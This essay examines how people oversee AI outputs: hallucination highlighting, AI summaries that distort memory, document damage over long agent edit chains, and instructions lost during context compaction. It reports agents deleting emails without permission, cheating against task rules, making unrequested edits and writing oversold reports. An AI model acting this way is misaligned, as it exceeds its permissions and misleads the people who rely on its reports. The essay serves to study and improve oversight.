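One reason people stop checking is that they rarely find errors. If each claim has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, a person who checks 50 claims will almost certainly find an error. If the chance is 1 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that they will find none, and stopping will seem sensible to them.

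Rarity should also affect people who keep looking. Suppose a sentence in a summary seems slightly at odds with its source, and that this impression is ten times as likely when the sentence is wrong as when it is right. If *π* is the share of sentences that are wrong, Bayes' rule gives the odds that this one is wrong as

10 × *π* / (1 − *π*).

When a sentence seems to conflict with the source, the probability that it is actually wrong is 71 percent if a fifth of all sentences are wrong, but only 9 percent if one in a hundred is. A reader who has learned to expect accurate summaries will conclude that they misread the source. They will usually be right, but they will also accept the real errors.

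Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people searching luggage X-rays for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. Dratsch and colleagues kept the share of wrong suggestions fixed, so their experiment can't show how large the effect would be for AI advice, let alone for summaries.

### Highlights and explanations

In principle, an interface can counter both problems by marking the doubtful sentences, so that the reader has fewer to look up and each is more likely to be wrong. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested such markings on 12 people working in Japanese.

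The researchers had GPT-5 write fictional company documents, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge, and then write 100 replies to questions about them. They planted up to two errors in each reply, one that contradicted the documents and one that the documents didn't support, and 63 replies contained at least one error. Participants had five minutes per reply to answer three multiple-choice questions about the subject, and they could press a button to open the documents. Each participant used four displays, with 20 replies on each.

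| Display | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| One color for contradictions, another for unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Two colors, with a short explanation of each flag | 86.9% |

With two colors, wrong answers fell from 21.9 to 12.5 percent. The differences among the three highlighted displays were small enough to be due to chance. The quiz measured whether people came away with the right information, which is arguably what matters to them, but its results are not a detection rate because nobody had to point out an error.

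People took about 11 percent longer with two colors than with one on the replies they finished in time. Explanations didn't clearly add time or accuracy, but participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful. Asking users which display they prefer therefore looks like a poor way to choose one.

Explanations may even have discouraged people from looking at the source. With two colors, participants opened the documents about 12 times per 20 replies, more than with any other display. With explanations added, they opened them about 9 times, so they answered at least half of the quizzes without opening the documents. Only 37 percent of the replies were free of planted errors, so they probably skipped the source for some faulty ones. Several wrote that the explanations saved effort or could stand in for the relevant passage. However, the evidence that the explanations caused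 the drop is weak, and Kamei and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations helped people detect hallucinations, though it took them longer.

The highlights in this experiment were also unusually good. GPT-5, which had written the material, marked all 104 sentences that contained planted errors and wrongly marked only 19 of the 501 supported sentences. The decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested did much worse on harder material, so a reader with an ordinary checker can expect less help.

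To test the effect of bad highlights, the researchers gave everyone a final set of 20 replies and reversed the labels on half of them. Participants got 78.6 percent of the answers right on the replies with reversed labels and 90.0 percent on the others. The lower score is almost the same as the score with no highlighting, so wrong labels might cancel the benefit without doing further harm. This reading is tentative because the final set used different replies and everyone saw it last.

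The experiment did not test showing readers a quotation from the source beside each claim. If readers treat an explanation as a substitute for the document, they may treat a quotation the same way.

### When the reader's memory is the source

People also read summaries of things they saw themselves, such as a meeting or an accident. They often have no transcript or recording, so they check the summary against their memory. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that this check can fail because the summary alters what people report remembering. The figures below come from SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) unless another source is named.

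The researchers began with two short, nearly identical animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, five from each model for each clip.

Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. Each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and on average they omitted 51.6 percent of the central details. Sixty percent added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. Asking for 300 words about 25 seconds of animation probably encouraged padding, but it hardly explains why the models left out the main event. The test used only two cartoon clips and one prompt, so the result may not carry over to written sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination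 rate of any model when Vectara launched its current ranking of text summaries.

Anyone who replayed the clip while reading would notice that the crash was missing, but participants in the second part of the study couldn't replay it. They watched one of the clips, came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary, and then answered 12 two-choice questions. The analysis covered 328 people.

Some participants read an accurate summary. For the others, the researchers edited AI-written summaries to change the stop sign to a yield sign, or the reverse. The experiment tested the effect of a plausible false detail, and it doesn't show whether leaving the collision out of a summary would make people forget it.

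Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) gives the same two rates and adds that it made no difference whether the researchers described the summary's author as an AI or a person. People's trust in AI and familiarity with it did not protect them either. Because 96.6 percent correctly remembered whether it was day or night, they had not forgotten the clip in general.

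Guessing would score 50 percent on a two-choice question, so a score of 44.8 percent suggests that some people were following the inaccurate summary. Some participants may never have noticed the sign and relied on the summary instead, so the result doesn't establish that the summary erased a memory. The accurate summary gave readers the right answer, so the 39-point gap combines the help from one summary with the harm from the other.

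The timing may have strengthened the effect, because people read the summary in the same session as the memory test. The study closely follows 1978 experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues, who found that misleading information reduced accuracy more when people received it just before the test than right after the event. Similar timing can occur outside the lab, such as when a police officer rereads a summary shortly before testifying.

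PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes another experiment, with a weaker result. People who read a misleading AI summary had slightly more false memories than people in the control and honest conditions, but the difference could have been due to chance. A conversation with a misleading chatbot had the largest effect. A misleading summary can distort memory, but it is still unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory.

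A summary can also shift opinions, including those of sceptical readers. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw both AI summaries and user reviews, and mostly said they preferred the reviews. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research at the University of California, San Diego, in which people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading human-written reviews. Warning readers won't help much if they are already wary and don't notice the influence.

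This is a bigger problem for slant, as in "just $8,900", than for plain errors, because looking up the figure may not undo the impression the wording left. For a meeting or an interview, a sensible precaution is to write down the main points before opening the summary and to check any disagreement against the recording.

### Whether design and duty can fix this

A supporter of transformation tasks could still reply that these failures come from design and organization, which people can change. Search pages give readers little reason to open a link, and casual users aren't accountable to anyone. Kamei's highlights show that a better display can help, at least when the underlying checker is good.

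The evidence on assigned responsibility is more mixed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions new court rules requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". But Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observed that invented citations kept appearing despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers. Such measures clearly haven't been enough on their own. They may still have prevented many invented citations, but nobody can count how many without a comparison group of similar lawyers who weren't subject to them.

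An experiment on police reports more directly supports making people review what they read. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in an AI-generated report can distort memory and perceptions of the incident. Two safeguards, one of them active review, gave partial protection. In the journal version, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), 432 participants first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and returned to the case a day later.

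"Active" may be the important word, because a signature at the bottom of a summary doesn't show whether the signer opened the source. If the council officer has to write a page number beside each claim about the flood barrier, they have to find the page, and a colleague can spot-check three references in a few minutes. That colleague should also get the full report and be asked to find something the summary left out.

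## Long chains of edits by agents

A person checking a single summary can compare it with the source. An agent, however, may edit the same document twenty times before anyone opens it, and each edit starts from the result of the last. If the third edit changes a figure by mistake, the fourth starts with the wrong figure, and a support check of the fourth edit against its input would not reveal the error.

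*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage builds up over long chains of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, simulates long editing jobs on documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

### Measuring damage with round trips

To grade edits directly, experts would have to write the correct result of every edit in every domain. DELEGATE-52 avoids this with round trips, in which a model makes an edit and then its inverse. For example, a model gets an accounting ledger and an instruction to split it into one file per expense category. In a new session with no record of the first, it gets those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. If it did both jobs perfectly, the merged ledger matches the original.

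In each round trip, the model receives a document and an instruction to edit it, then receives the edited document and an instruction to reverse the edit. The score is the similarity between the original document and the document after the second edit, from 0 to 100 percent. The next round trip starts from that last document and usually uses a different pair of instructions. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order when sorting, the instruction tells the model to save that information in a separate file.

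For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that splits a document into parts, such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients, and compares those parts, so a changed amount lowers the score but an extra blank line does not.

Writing 52 such programs is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure could replace them. They compared each measure's ranking with that of their own programs on about 4,600 cases in which the returned document was close to the original in length, using a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Measures of overlapping text reached about 0.40, and GPT-5.4 acting as a judge reached 0.47. The overlap measures penalized harmless surface changes, while the judge tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. An agent that relies on another model to check whether a document is intact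 may therefore accept a damaged one.

A model can score well on a round trip even if it does the first edit badly, as long as the edit is easy to undo. This is how the mistranslated "tit for tat" came back perfect from back-translation. GPT-5.4 reviewed some 12,400 steps and judged that the model had attempted only part of the instruction in about one in six of them. The scores therefore measure how well content survives, and probably overstate how well the models edit.

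### What happened to the documents

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on short documents of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, or roughly five to eight pages. After 20 interactions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.9 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 percent. The best three models lost or corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average.

The losses varied greatly by domain. Python code stayed almost intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard for delegated work, a nearly undamaged final document, in only 11 of the 52 domains. In single round trips by GPT-5.2, science and engineering files averaged 97 percent and everyday documents 90 percent. Documents with repeated structure survived better than ordinary prose.

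The losses also grew with the size of the document. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores in percent.

| Document size | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

The gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from 7 points after one round trip to more than 30 after ten. Each row covers only five domains, so the individual figures are rough.

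In the main experiment, the context also included distractor files, which the task did not require. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by less than half a point after two interactions, but by 6 points after 20. A short trial would have shown almost none of this benefit.

GPT-5.4 did more damage when its edits varied. It scored about 87 percent after repeating the same pair of edits ten times, but 67 percent after rotating through different edits on the same documents. Longer chains lowered the score further, to 59 percent after 100 interactions, and it was still falling.

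The kind of damage depends on the model. Laban and colleagues counted the parts of each document before and after a round trip, treated any shortfall as deletion and attributed the rest of the loss to corruption. Deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for weak models such as GPT-4o, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Counting a ledger's entries is a quick coverage check that would catch much of GPT-4o's damage but miss most of the damage by the Claude models, which usually left entries in place but with errors.

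### Why the losses do not compound evenly

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 percent after one round trip. If every later round trip kept the same share of what remained, the score after ten would be

0.968<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.72, or 72 percent.

The observed score was 80.9 percent. The gap is probably due to uneven failures. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points, and these failures account for most of the lost score.

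| Model | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Runs with one in ten round trips | Share of losses from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 96.4% | 96% |

Rare, large failures would not be enough to explain the gap if they struck at random. If every document ran the same independent risk in every round, the average would still come to 72 percent. The failures also have to fall repeatedly on the same documents. Suppose 84 percent of documents never lose anything and the other 16 percent lose a fifth of their remaining content in every round. The average after one round is again 96.8 percent, but after ten it is

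0.84 + 0.16 × 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.86, or 86 percent.

The safe documents stay safe, and the vulnerable ones have less and less left to lose.

Gemini's failures seem to cluster. If each round had carried an independent 6.5 percent risk, 49 percent of runs would have had a critical failure by the end, but only 38 percent did. This may be partly because each document had only five to ten pairs of edits, so the later rounds repeated edits that had not caused a critical failure before.

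Few documents therefore score near the average. Critical failures lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points per run among the 38 percent that had one. A user who delegated such a job would most likely get back a document in good condition, but with a substantial risk of getting a badly damaged one.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of legal work, uses a scoring rule that suits this pattern. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination against its source documents. A contract summary with 19 correct clauses and one invented one would score 95 percent on a simple average, but the correct clauses would do little to help a lawyer who relied on the invented one.

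### What a spot check can find

Among the DELEGATE-52 runs without a critical failure in the first round trip, about a third of Gemini's and nearly half of GPT-5.4's had one later. These results give little support to the common practice of building trust in an agent by watching its first few steps closely and then leaving it alone.

Checking steps at random is not much better. If one of ten round trips goes badly wrong, a person who inspects two of them has a 20 percent chance of picking the bad one. Sampling the final document is more efficient, since the damage usually stays there. If a fifth of a ledger's entries are wrong, checking ten random entries against the original finds at least one error 89 percent of the time. But if only one entry out of 400 is wrong, the same check finds it 2.5 percent of the time.

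This assumes that the person knows what the final document should contain. In a round trip it should equal the original, but in real work the edits are supposed to change it. A bookkeeper can still check properties that the edits should not change. Splitting and merging a ledger should preserve the number of entries, the total, and the total for each month, and a program can compare all of these after every step with almost no effort. Saving a copy after each step also lets the bookkeeper go back to the last good version. An essay has no equivalent of a total, so a long chain of edits to prose is much harder to supervise.

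### How far the results apply to real agents

Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python, and all four did worse with the tools than without them. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent, and GPT-4.1's from 49.5 to 40.4 percent.

Programmers objected to the choice of tools. Many coding agents change a file with a search-and-replace command, which leaves the other lines untouched. A model given only commands to read and write whole files has to reproduce the document to change one word, so it has the same opportunities to introduce errors as a model without tools. The models could have avoided this by writing Python programs to make the edits, but they had to come up with that approach themselves. The objection is a good one for small corrections, but it has less force for a job like splitting a ledger by category, where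 every line moves and the model has to decide which category each expense belongs to.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response by the paper's authors, accepts much of this. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human intervention and a simplified set of tools, and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools. It also notes that the study did not measure whether users completed their tasks or were satisfied. For strong models, it reports 19 to 34 percent degradation over 20 interactions, but less than 1 percent for Python.

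Models are also improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o ended with a score of 14.7 percent, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, ended with 71.5 percent. Developers have released stronger models since, so the 25 percent loss is probably too pessimistic for the best current ones. The unevenness may last longer. Laban and colleagues found that stronger models had critical failures later and in fewer rounds, while small errors remained about as common. If that continues, users will see increasingly long runs of clean work before a large failure, and people learn from such runs to stop checking.

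### Changes that nobody requested

An agent can also carry out an instruction correctly but change something else along the way. Programmers can measure this more easily than other users because they can undo part of a change and rerun the tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) applied this method to every block of code that agents had written to fix reported bugs. On average, 11 percent of the blocks were unnecessary, and 89 percent of the unnecessary blocks changed how the program behaved.

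Some additions are useful. On the same tasks, most of what agents wrote beyond the human developers' changes was tests and documentation. When the researchers planted bugs, the agents' new or improved tests caught 5 percent that the official tests missed. But useful additions still have to be reviewed, and a person who expected a three-line fix may read 60 lines less carefully.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) classified 530 repairs that passed their tests but changed far more than necessary. About 64 percent added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63 percent solved the task from scratch when a local correction would have been enough; many did both. In a family of open-weight models, the larger ones fixed more bugs but were not consistently better at leaving the rest of the code unchanged. Telling the models to preserve the existing code helped at every size.

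Limiting what an edit can touch protects documents more reliably. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for scientific manuscripts in which the model proposes a change to a small range of lines. The system accepts the change only if the paper still compiles and passes a check of its evidence. Readers compared 16 pairs of papers, one edited this way and one with the whole section rewritten, and preferred the small edit every time when the facts had to stay the same. Limited edits can still be wrong, and in a larger test about 15 percent of the accepted changes failed a strict check of whether they had fixed the fault.

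A small, correct edit can destroy work if the agent saves it over a newer version. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to retitle a paper. After the agent reads the file, a co-author rewrites a section. When the agent saves its retitled copy, it overwrites the co-author's changes. The title is right and the paper compiles. Comparing the saved file with the agent's input would also show nothing missing, because the input predates the co-author's changes. A program can prevent this by checking, before it saves, that the file hasn't changed since the agent read it.

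### Instructions lost when an agent condenses its context

Long jobs involve another transformation that users rarely see, which engineers call compaction. An agent's context holds the instructions, its own messages and the results of its actions, and on a job of several hours this can exceed the model's limit. The software then has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. The agent loses any instruction that the summary leaves out.

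Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after reports of an agent deleting a user's email. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was condensed. They then sent a scripted message telling it to continue, which did not give permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

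Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred partly because some summaries had also changed the task. In one session, the summary changed "suggest deletions" to deleting promotional and spam email.

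That experiment used one fairly weak model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on a task that takes hours, rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The instructions contained three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

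As with the edited documents, results varied widely around the average. The first summary kept 69 percent of the rules, and 36 percent survived all ten summaries. If each summary had kept only 69 percent of what was left, less than 3 percent would have survived. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

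The agents that cheated in this study had started before the first summary, so losing the rules did not cause the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead to the loss of the rules, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

They also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before the context was condensed. The summaries that followed kept 81 percent of them. They lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because a model writing such a summary includes what it needs to continue. A missing feature request would often be apparent from the unfinished code, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing module" may appear only in the conversation.

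This also explains why ordinary benchmarks seldom reveal the problem. For the two models with the largest contexts, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, condensing more often had no measurable effect on task scores. The goal stayed the same, and the agents could reread their own files.

A lost instruction is a failure of coverage in a summary that no person reads. It is unusually easy to prevent, because the user's instructions are short and software can identify them in advance. Wang and colleagues built a program that extracts the standing instructions, keeps them apart from the summary and adds them to the new context. Across three kinds of task, ordinary condensing kept 17 percent of these instructions, while the separate list kept over 90 percent. Asking the summarizing model to pay special attention to them worked less well and kept fewer than 40 percent in long conversations. A user whose agent lacks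 such a list can put the rules in a file and tell the agent to reread it regularly, though the agent may lose that instruction too.

### Agents' reports on their own work

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a report, which is also a transformation. The source is the record of what the agent did. A support check would compare each claim with that record, and a coverage check would look for failed attempts that the report omits. Few users can do either by hand. In two of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the average run produced several hundred thousand tokens. If the software condensed the context during the run, the agent itself may be writing the report from a summary of what it did.

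A report can also oversell a result even when every figure is accurate. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find a faster way to process invoices, and the agent describes a 3 percent time saving as a major improvement. Someone who knows that an earlier method saved 20 percent would see the exaggeration, but a manager who has only the report may not know how large a saving to expect.

Asking an agent to review its own work helps only moderately. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu had agents check their own changes for unnecessary code. The agents found 36 percent of it, and about a third of what they flagged was needed. A program that removed blocks and reran the available tests found 67 percent, but more than half of what it removed was needed. In a change of 100 blocks with 11 unnecessary ones, the agent would flag about six and be right about four, while the program would remove about sixteen and be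 right about seven. The program's mistakes are less serious than they sound, because 89 percent of the reduced patches still solved the task.

A better report makes the reader depend less on the agent's judgement. When an agent writes "All tests pass", the reader has to believe the claim or investigate it. If the software that ran the tests inserts the result itself, with the number of tests run and skipped, the agent can't embellish it. This works for anything a program can record, such as which files changed or how many ledger entries went in and came out. A reader who knows the subject still has to assess the agent's account of why it did something or how much a result matters.

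### Checking within teams of agents

One remedy is to have other agents check the edits, but a second checker's benefit can be canceled if each agent checks less carefully because another is also checking. Suppose one agent working alone catches 60 percent of errors, and agents miss errors independently of each other. Two agents that check just as carefully would together catch 84 percent. If each relies on the other and catches only 35 percent, together they would catch 58 percent, slightly fewer than the one agent did, at twice the cost.

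A sensible precaution is to make a particular agent responsible for each check, so that none can leave it to the others. On a ledger, one agent's only task could be to compare the totals after each edit, with the authority to stop the job when they differ.

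## Choosing checkable tasks as an oversight policy

Premise 4 is that enough valuable work can take a checkable form. This depends partly on how long checking takes, because there is nothing to gain from delegating if checking the work takes as long as doing it.

### When a check is worth its cost

A person can do a job themselves, or have a model do it and check the result. Delegating with a check costs less when

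*C* > *i* + *k* + *p* · *d* · *R* + *p* · (1 − *d*) · *L*.

The costs are in minutes:

- *C* is the cost of doing the work oneself.
- *i* is the cost of instructing the model.
- *k* is the cost of checking the output.
- *p* is the chance that the output contains an error.
- *d* is the chance that the check catches an error that is there.
- *R* is the cost of repairing an error the check has caught.
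- *L* is the loss if the check misses it, including other people's time.

Suppose a summary would take 180 minutes to write, 5 to request and 60 to check. The model's summary has a 12 percent chance of containing an error, and the check catches 70 percent of errors. Repairing one takes 10 minutes, and a missed one costs 600. Delegating with a check then costs

5 + 60 + 0.12 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.12 × 0.3 × 600 ≈ 87 minutes.

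That is less than half the cost of writing the summary. But delegating without a check costs 5 + 0.12 × 600 = 77 minutes, which is less still. The check is worth its cost only if

*k* < *p* · *d* · (*L* − *R*),

which in this example means that a missed error has to cost more than about 724 minutes. The table shows how the best choice changes with the loss.

| Loss from a missed error | Do the work oneself | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
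|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 180 | 73 | 29 |
| 600 minutes | 180 | 87 | 77 |
| 1,500 minutes | 180 | 120 | 185 |
| 5,000 minutes | 180 | 246 | 605 |

The table assumes that people never make mistakes in their own work, and under that assumption the last row favors doing the most important work oneself. Checked delegation leaves an error in 3.6 percent of summaries. Someone who makes errors in 4 percent of their own summaries would do better to delegate and check, however high the stakes.

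The table also compares only a full check with no check. A person who spends 20 minutes looking up just the names, dates and amounts might catch half the errors. At a loss of 600 minutes per missed error, the total would be about 62 minutes, less than with either a full check or none. The 70 percent catch rate may be optimistic, given how often the radiologists in the mammogram experiment accepted wrong ratings. At 40 percent, the full check is worthwhile only if the loss from a missed error exceeds 1,260 minutes.

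Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should keep checking. Suppose that finding an error takes *κ* minutes of searching on average, and that *ε* is the chance that the draft still contains one. Another minute of checking finds it with a probability of about *ε*/*κ*, which saves *L* − *R* minutes. The person should stop when the expected saving falls to one minute, which happens at

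*ε* = *κ* / (*L* − *R*).

With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *L* = 600, that is 0.85 percent. The formula does not include the model's error rate. A better model lets the person stop checking sooner, but the finished work contains as many errors as before, until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making the output easier to check lowers *κ*, so fewer errors remain. This is a good reason to choose tasks by how easy they are to check as well as by how well the model does them.

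Checking time also limits how much time delegation can save. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, estimates the savings for an expert who tries the model, reviews its output and does the task themselves if the output is unsatisfactory. According to Lijo's restatement of the figures for GPT-5, the expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5 to write one. If the expert has to redo 61 percent of the drafts from scratch, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as it would without the model. If no draft needed correction, it would still go only 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement that models are roughly 100 times faster than experts counts only the model's time. If reviewing a draft took a tenth of the time the expert needs to do the task, the work could go at most about nine times as fast.

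### Who pays for a missed error

The person who checks spends the 60 minutes, but the loss from a missed error often falls on someone else. Suppose a missed error takes 2,000 minutes of an organization's time, including 500 from the employee who missed it. The check then saves the organization an expected 167 minutes. It saves the employee only 41, which is less than the 60 spent checking, so the employee is better off skipping it.

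*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically. In its model, workers do a job by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small difference in how well they spot errors can abruptly change which option they choose. More capable AI can make the results worse, because it leads workers who are poor at spotting errors to delegate work they would have done better themselves.

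Huang and colleagues show how their model fits real data using records of a clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician alone got 17 of 38 cases completely right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15 and took a third less time. The two-case drop could easily be chance, but an employer who measured only speed would count the clinician's use of the AI as a success.

One possible remedy is to reward checking that the organization can observe. In a summary, page references beside the claims would make the checking visible.

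People may also skip checks because they overestimate the model. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. In one experiment, 30 percent of the briefs contained a planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and Lijo told it to count 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error. When he gave it the true error rate, it missed no errors. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let 22.5 percent of the briefs through with a wrong figure. Counted this way, it saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

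Warning the reviewer to treat the claimed error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. The problem was entirely a failure to look, because the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one. The reviewer was a single AI model, so people may behave differently.

Sometimes strangers have to do the checking. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how AI affected programmes that pay for reports of security flaws. Reports became very easy to write, but maintainers still had to investigate each one. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed its programme after the share of confirmed reports fell below 5 percent.

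### Checking a sample

An organization that produces thousands of summaries can't check them all, but it can check a random sample. If a share *q* of all claims are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* claims contains at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

When 1 percent of claims are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong claim. If all 299 are right, the organization can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent.

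The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of claims. Suppose an organization produces 1,000 summaries a month, each with ten claims, and looking up a claim takes two minutes. Checking every claim would take 333 hours, while checking a sample of 299 would take about ten.

The calculation assumes that the checker catches every error in the sample. A checker who catches 70 percent of errors needs to check 427 claims for the same assurance. The claims should also come from different summaries, because errors cluster within summaries. Checking ten claims in each of 30 summaries provides less information than checking one claim in each of 300.

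A sample can also show that further checking isn't worthwhile. The AI that drafted Lijo's briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them, which put its error rate below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At the prices in that experiment, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5 percent, so the organization in the example could have stopped checking. This result applies only to that kind of task, and a new version of the model has to be sampled again.

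Sampling leaves most errors uncorrected. If 100 of the 10,000 claims are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three of them, and the other 97 will remain. That is acceptable if each error wastes five minutes of someone's time, because the 97 errors would waste about eight hours in total, while checking the remaining claims would take 323 hours.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a single disastrous error. If one of the 10,000 claims states a fatal dose, the sample has a 3 percent chance of including it. Long editing jobs have the same problem, since rare, large failures caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52. The organization should check every dose, payment and legal deadline, and sample only the claims whose errors would do limited harm.

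### Turning an open task into checkable steps

Checking an output, whether in full or by sampling, requires something to compare it with, and an essay written from training knowledge comes with nothing of that kind. A user can often supply the missing material by dividing the job into steps. For example, the council might want a report on why its pumping stations have failed over the past ten years.

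1. The model searches for documents, and an officer approves the ones to use, as in the two-step method for retrieval.
2. The model copies out every passage that bears on a list of questions, such as when each station failed, for how long and why. A program confirms that each quotation matches its source word for word, and the officer or a second model looks for passages the first one missed.
3. The model writes the report using only these extracts, and notes beside each sentence which extract supports it. The officer checks each sentence against its extract, then goes through the extracts to see whether the report has left out anything important.

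If the sources run to 100 pages and the extracts to four, the final checks involve only those four pages. Someone still has to make sure the extracts contain everything important, so the coverage problem remains. But looking for answers to ten specific questions is easier than deciding what matters in 100 pages.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) tested a similar method, in which a model selects passages from the sources before it writes from them. This cut the time people spent checking facts by almost 50 percent, largely because they had much shorter passages to read. The writing was as good as or better than that of existing methods. According to *LAQuer* (2025), selecting passages in advance takes more computation at the writing stage, but tracing a statement to its source later then takes much less.

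Extraction has its own risk because a sentence can mean something different outside its paragraph. "The pump was out of service" may refer to planned maintenance that the previous sentence describes. Extracts should include some of the surrounding text, even though this makes them longer.

Google DeepMind's framework for delegation makes this kind of division a general rule, which Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition." A system delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until the pieces match the available checks, such as unit tests or formal proofs. The paper proposes this rule but does not test whether it improves results.

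The rule may also leave pieces of work that no one can verify. For example, the report on the pumping stations might end by recommending that the council replace two of them. The extracts can support the facts behind that recommendation, but not the recommendation itself. Tomašev and colleagues cite designing a compelling logo as a highly subjective task, where a person has to supply the standard through repeated feedback. The council's report can at least separate its recommendations from its findings, so that the officer knows which sentences need judgement.

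Splitting a task also adds work. Tomašev and colleagues exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, because arranging and verifying the delegation could take more effort than the task is worth. They also warn that people who receive too many requests for approval will eventually approve them without looking. An officer who must approve each extract separately may check less carefully than one who gets a single list with the doubtful extracts marked.

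### Objections

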